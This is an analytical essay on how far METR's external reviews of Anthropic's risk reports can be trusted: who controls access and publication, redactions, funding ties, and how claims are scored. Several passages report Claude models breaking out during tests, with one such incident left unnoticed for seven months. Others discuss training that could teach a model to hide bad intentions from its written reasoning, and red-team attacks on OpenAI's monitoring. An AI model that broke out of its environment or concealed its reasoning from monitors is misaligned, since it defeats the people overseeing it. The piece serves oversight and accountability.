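METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, drew on a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data, both supplied by Anthropic. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models covered, those of July 15, were low, but thought it "plausible" that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

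These two judgments are compatible because the threshold doesn't measure harm. A doubling in the speed of AI progress can meet it. METR also published a study of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the increase to AI itself. The geometric midpoint of that range is 1.97. If that is the median, the chance that progress had fully doubled is close to a half, though the data ran into October and the speed may have been lower in July. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who had read her colleagues' study, thought Anthropic had already crossed a threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

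METR's "plausible" is vague in the same way as a developer's "cannot rule out". Some readers will take "plausible" to mean 20% and others 60%. METR could have included a number by adding one word.

METR agreed with Anthropic's rating in all five reviews. The ratings may all have been correct, but a reader who expects agreement learns little from it. METR's reservations are more informative because they varied much more, from a few doubts about detection in 2025 to a rejected argument in May and a possible threshold crossing in November.

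### Who grants access, who approves the text and who pays

Anthropic decides what METR sees, and it has had some power over what METR publishes. The terms have differed between reviews.

| Review | What METR saw | Anthropic's power over the text | What Anthropic did with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 28, 2025 | Unredacted report, internal materials, written and spoken answers | Review before publication, under a nondisclosure agreement | Made no changes |
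| October 20, 2026 | Internal report only | Veto over publication, and redaction | No redactions, but METR made minor changes after Anthropic's comments |
| November 5, 2026 | Private report and extensive unpublished data | Redaction of non-public information | Redacted heavily in the study of research speed |

In 2025 METR thought it reasonable for Anthropic to check the text, because the material was sensitive, and understood informally that the check was meant to prevent leaks. METR says it changed no conclusions because of the check, and Jurkovic and colleagues say the same about theirs. A veto can still influence a review even if the company never uses it, because the reviewers know about it while they write. Readers also never learn about a review that a company blocked.

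Even with the access it had, METR couldn't always verify what Anthropic told it. In 2025 METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, for example that nobody had trained the model in a way that would hide a relevant ability. METR can't publish the answers. It wanted to compare them with what employees said privately, but by the time it published it had interviewed only one, whose account matched the company's. METR also had no direct way to check Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into different models.

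In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, METR said that Anthropic's redactions in November included some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were redacted because they were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that METR had complete independence in reaching its conclusions.

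Even if both reasons are sound, outsiders still have to take METR's word for the result, much as they previously took Anthropic's. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's team had some internal disagreements about the findings, and readers might learn what these were if they could see the evidence.

According to Scripps News, METR is funded by donations and does not accept payment for its evaluations. AI companies do give it access to models and let it use them for free, for research and engineering as well as evaluations. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

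These arrangements could make METR more lenient, because it needs companies' cooperation for future projects, or more inclined to find problems, because its donors worry about AI. METR's staff also have ties to the industry. Its founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* Cotra is married to Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). None of this shows that METR's judgments are biased, but it is a reason to consider a reviewer's incentives as well as a developer's.

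Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and help choose its directors, can also request an external review of a risk report. According to Mowshowitz's review of the August report, the Trust had not requested one for that report. If the Trust did request a review, the managers whose work it examines would not decide whether it took place, though the reviewer would still depend on them for data.

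### Scoring the claims under the verdict

Companies often support a "very low" rating for the risk of a catastrophe with claims about ordinary facts, and some of those claims have already turned out to be wrong, although nobody is likely to find out whether the rating itself was right.

In 2025, METR asked Anthropic whether training had put pressure on Opus 4's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to keep bad intentions out of what it writes. Anthropic first indicated that the pressure was "negligible". When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The correction took only a few weeks because the company could check the claim against its own records.

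The Next Web reported that a gap in Anthropic's biological-weapons filters for contractors' conversations lasted from May 2025 until April 2026. The gap was still open in February 2026, when Anthropic rated the risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible."

The most useful example is the claim that people would notice misbehaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search that found the three break-ins disclosed on July 30 missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic found those in August while collecting material for METR, and they contained a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

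The January incident was therefore already in Anthropic's records in February, when the company wrote that it "would likely expect" to have seen warning signs if its earlier models had been pursuing misaligned goals. It was also there in March, when METR counted the absence of major incidents in Opus 4.6's favour. Neither organisation knew about the incident at the time, and Anthropic did not find out for about seven months.

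Strictly speaking, the incident doesn't refute either statement. METR was referring to public use, and this happened in a test. Anthropic was referring to models that consistently pursue harmful goals, whereas Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access. People disagree about how much that excuses. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence of misaligned goals. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin includes the letter in a list of criticisms, which Mowshowitz reproduces. Anthropic later retreated from the letter.

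But both statements treat the absence of known incidents as evidence that few occurred, and the January case weakens that inference. A reader might have thought it equally likely that Anthropic notices 80% of serious incidents or only 20%, for an average of 50%. After one missed incident, the lower rate is four times as likely as the higher one, and the average falls to 32%. Counting the four tests as independent misses would lower it to about 20%, but one contractor built them all with the same kind of fault, so they should count as little more than one miss.

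Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known cases and no others of similar or worse severity. This is reassuring, but four cases are a small test of a search. A search that misses 53% of such cases would still find all four about one time in twenty, so the result can't rule out miss rates up to about 53% at the usual 95% standard. The people who designed the search also knew the four cases beforehand.

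A claim that someone would notice a problem can't be scored by waiting, because an unnoticed problem looks the same as no problem, so someone has to test the monitors on purpose. METR has done this at Anthropic and at OpenAI. In the OpenAI exercise, which METR described in October, one of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks attacking the internal monitoring. They too found previously unknown vulnerabilities.

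Scores on supporting claims would accumulate much faster than evidence about catastrophes. Suppose an evaluator says it is 95% sure of each of 20 independent claims. If each claim does have a 95% chance of being true, there is only a 1.6% chance that four or more are false. If each has an 80% chance, that rises to 59%. Four false claims would be strong evidence of overconfidence, and one or two reports contain at least 20 claims. Claims that share a weakness would fail together, so in practice a reader would need more than 20.

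Claims can be scored for accuracy only if they come with numbers. An evaluator who wrote "would likely expect" and turned out to be wrong can say afterwards that they meant 60%. The Brier score penalty would then be 0.36, compared with 0.90 if they had meant 95%. In 2025 METR recommended that Anthropic make more predictions about its models' performance in advance. It also asked the company to put more effort into recording incidents, so that a report of finding none would be more convincing.

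Reviewers can be scored in the same way. Mowshowitz says METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration in AI research, and then measured a speed-up of about 2x. METR also disclosed two security incidents of its own in August 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to publicly available models, and later probed METR's public systems. METR says it believes the attackers accessed no sensitive information, which is the same kind of verbal assurance that it reviews.

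### Embedded evaluators and compulsory audits

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company instead of reviewing a finished report. The Indian news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match this. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic is giving six METR staff "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers. McCandlish describes the arrangement as separate from METR's November study, which began earlier.

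An evaluator working on site at a developer can see failed tests, tests that were run twice and incidents that no report mentions. That would make it harder for the developer to publish only its best results. It might also help people find incidents sooner. The January incident went unnoticed for seven months and came to light because Anthropic was gathering records for outsiders.

Embedding evaluators in a company does less to limit the developer's control. Mother Jones points out that access still depends on company policy, and considers the arrangement far short of the independence that bank examiners have. Evaluators have a reason to avoid conflict if the company can end their access. If the company can redact the findings, the public gets a better-informed verdict but still can't check it. Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms for future reviews, so the veto in their agreement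 may not last.

Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public, which Scripps News expected in November, creates a different incentive, because American companies that sell shares can be liable to investors for leaving out important risks. A warning in the sale documents may therefore be there partly to reduce legal liability, and readers shouldn't treat it as a higher estimate of the same risk that the company's safety staff called "low".

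Illinois will require audits from 2028, so developers there will no longer be able to avoid scrutiny by declining to invite a reviewer. But mandatory audits alone achieved little in Gujarat, where false passes fell sharply only once engineers repeated some of the measurements and plants no longer chose and paid their own auditors. If AI developers choose and pay their auditors, and nobody reruns a sample of the tests, mandatory AI audits could be as uninformative as Gujarat's were before those changes.

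The law will also need enough qualified auditors. According to Business Standard, Barnes has said that METR is struggling to hire researchers despite the money it has raised, and that the number of people who can evaluate these systems independently is growing too slowly.
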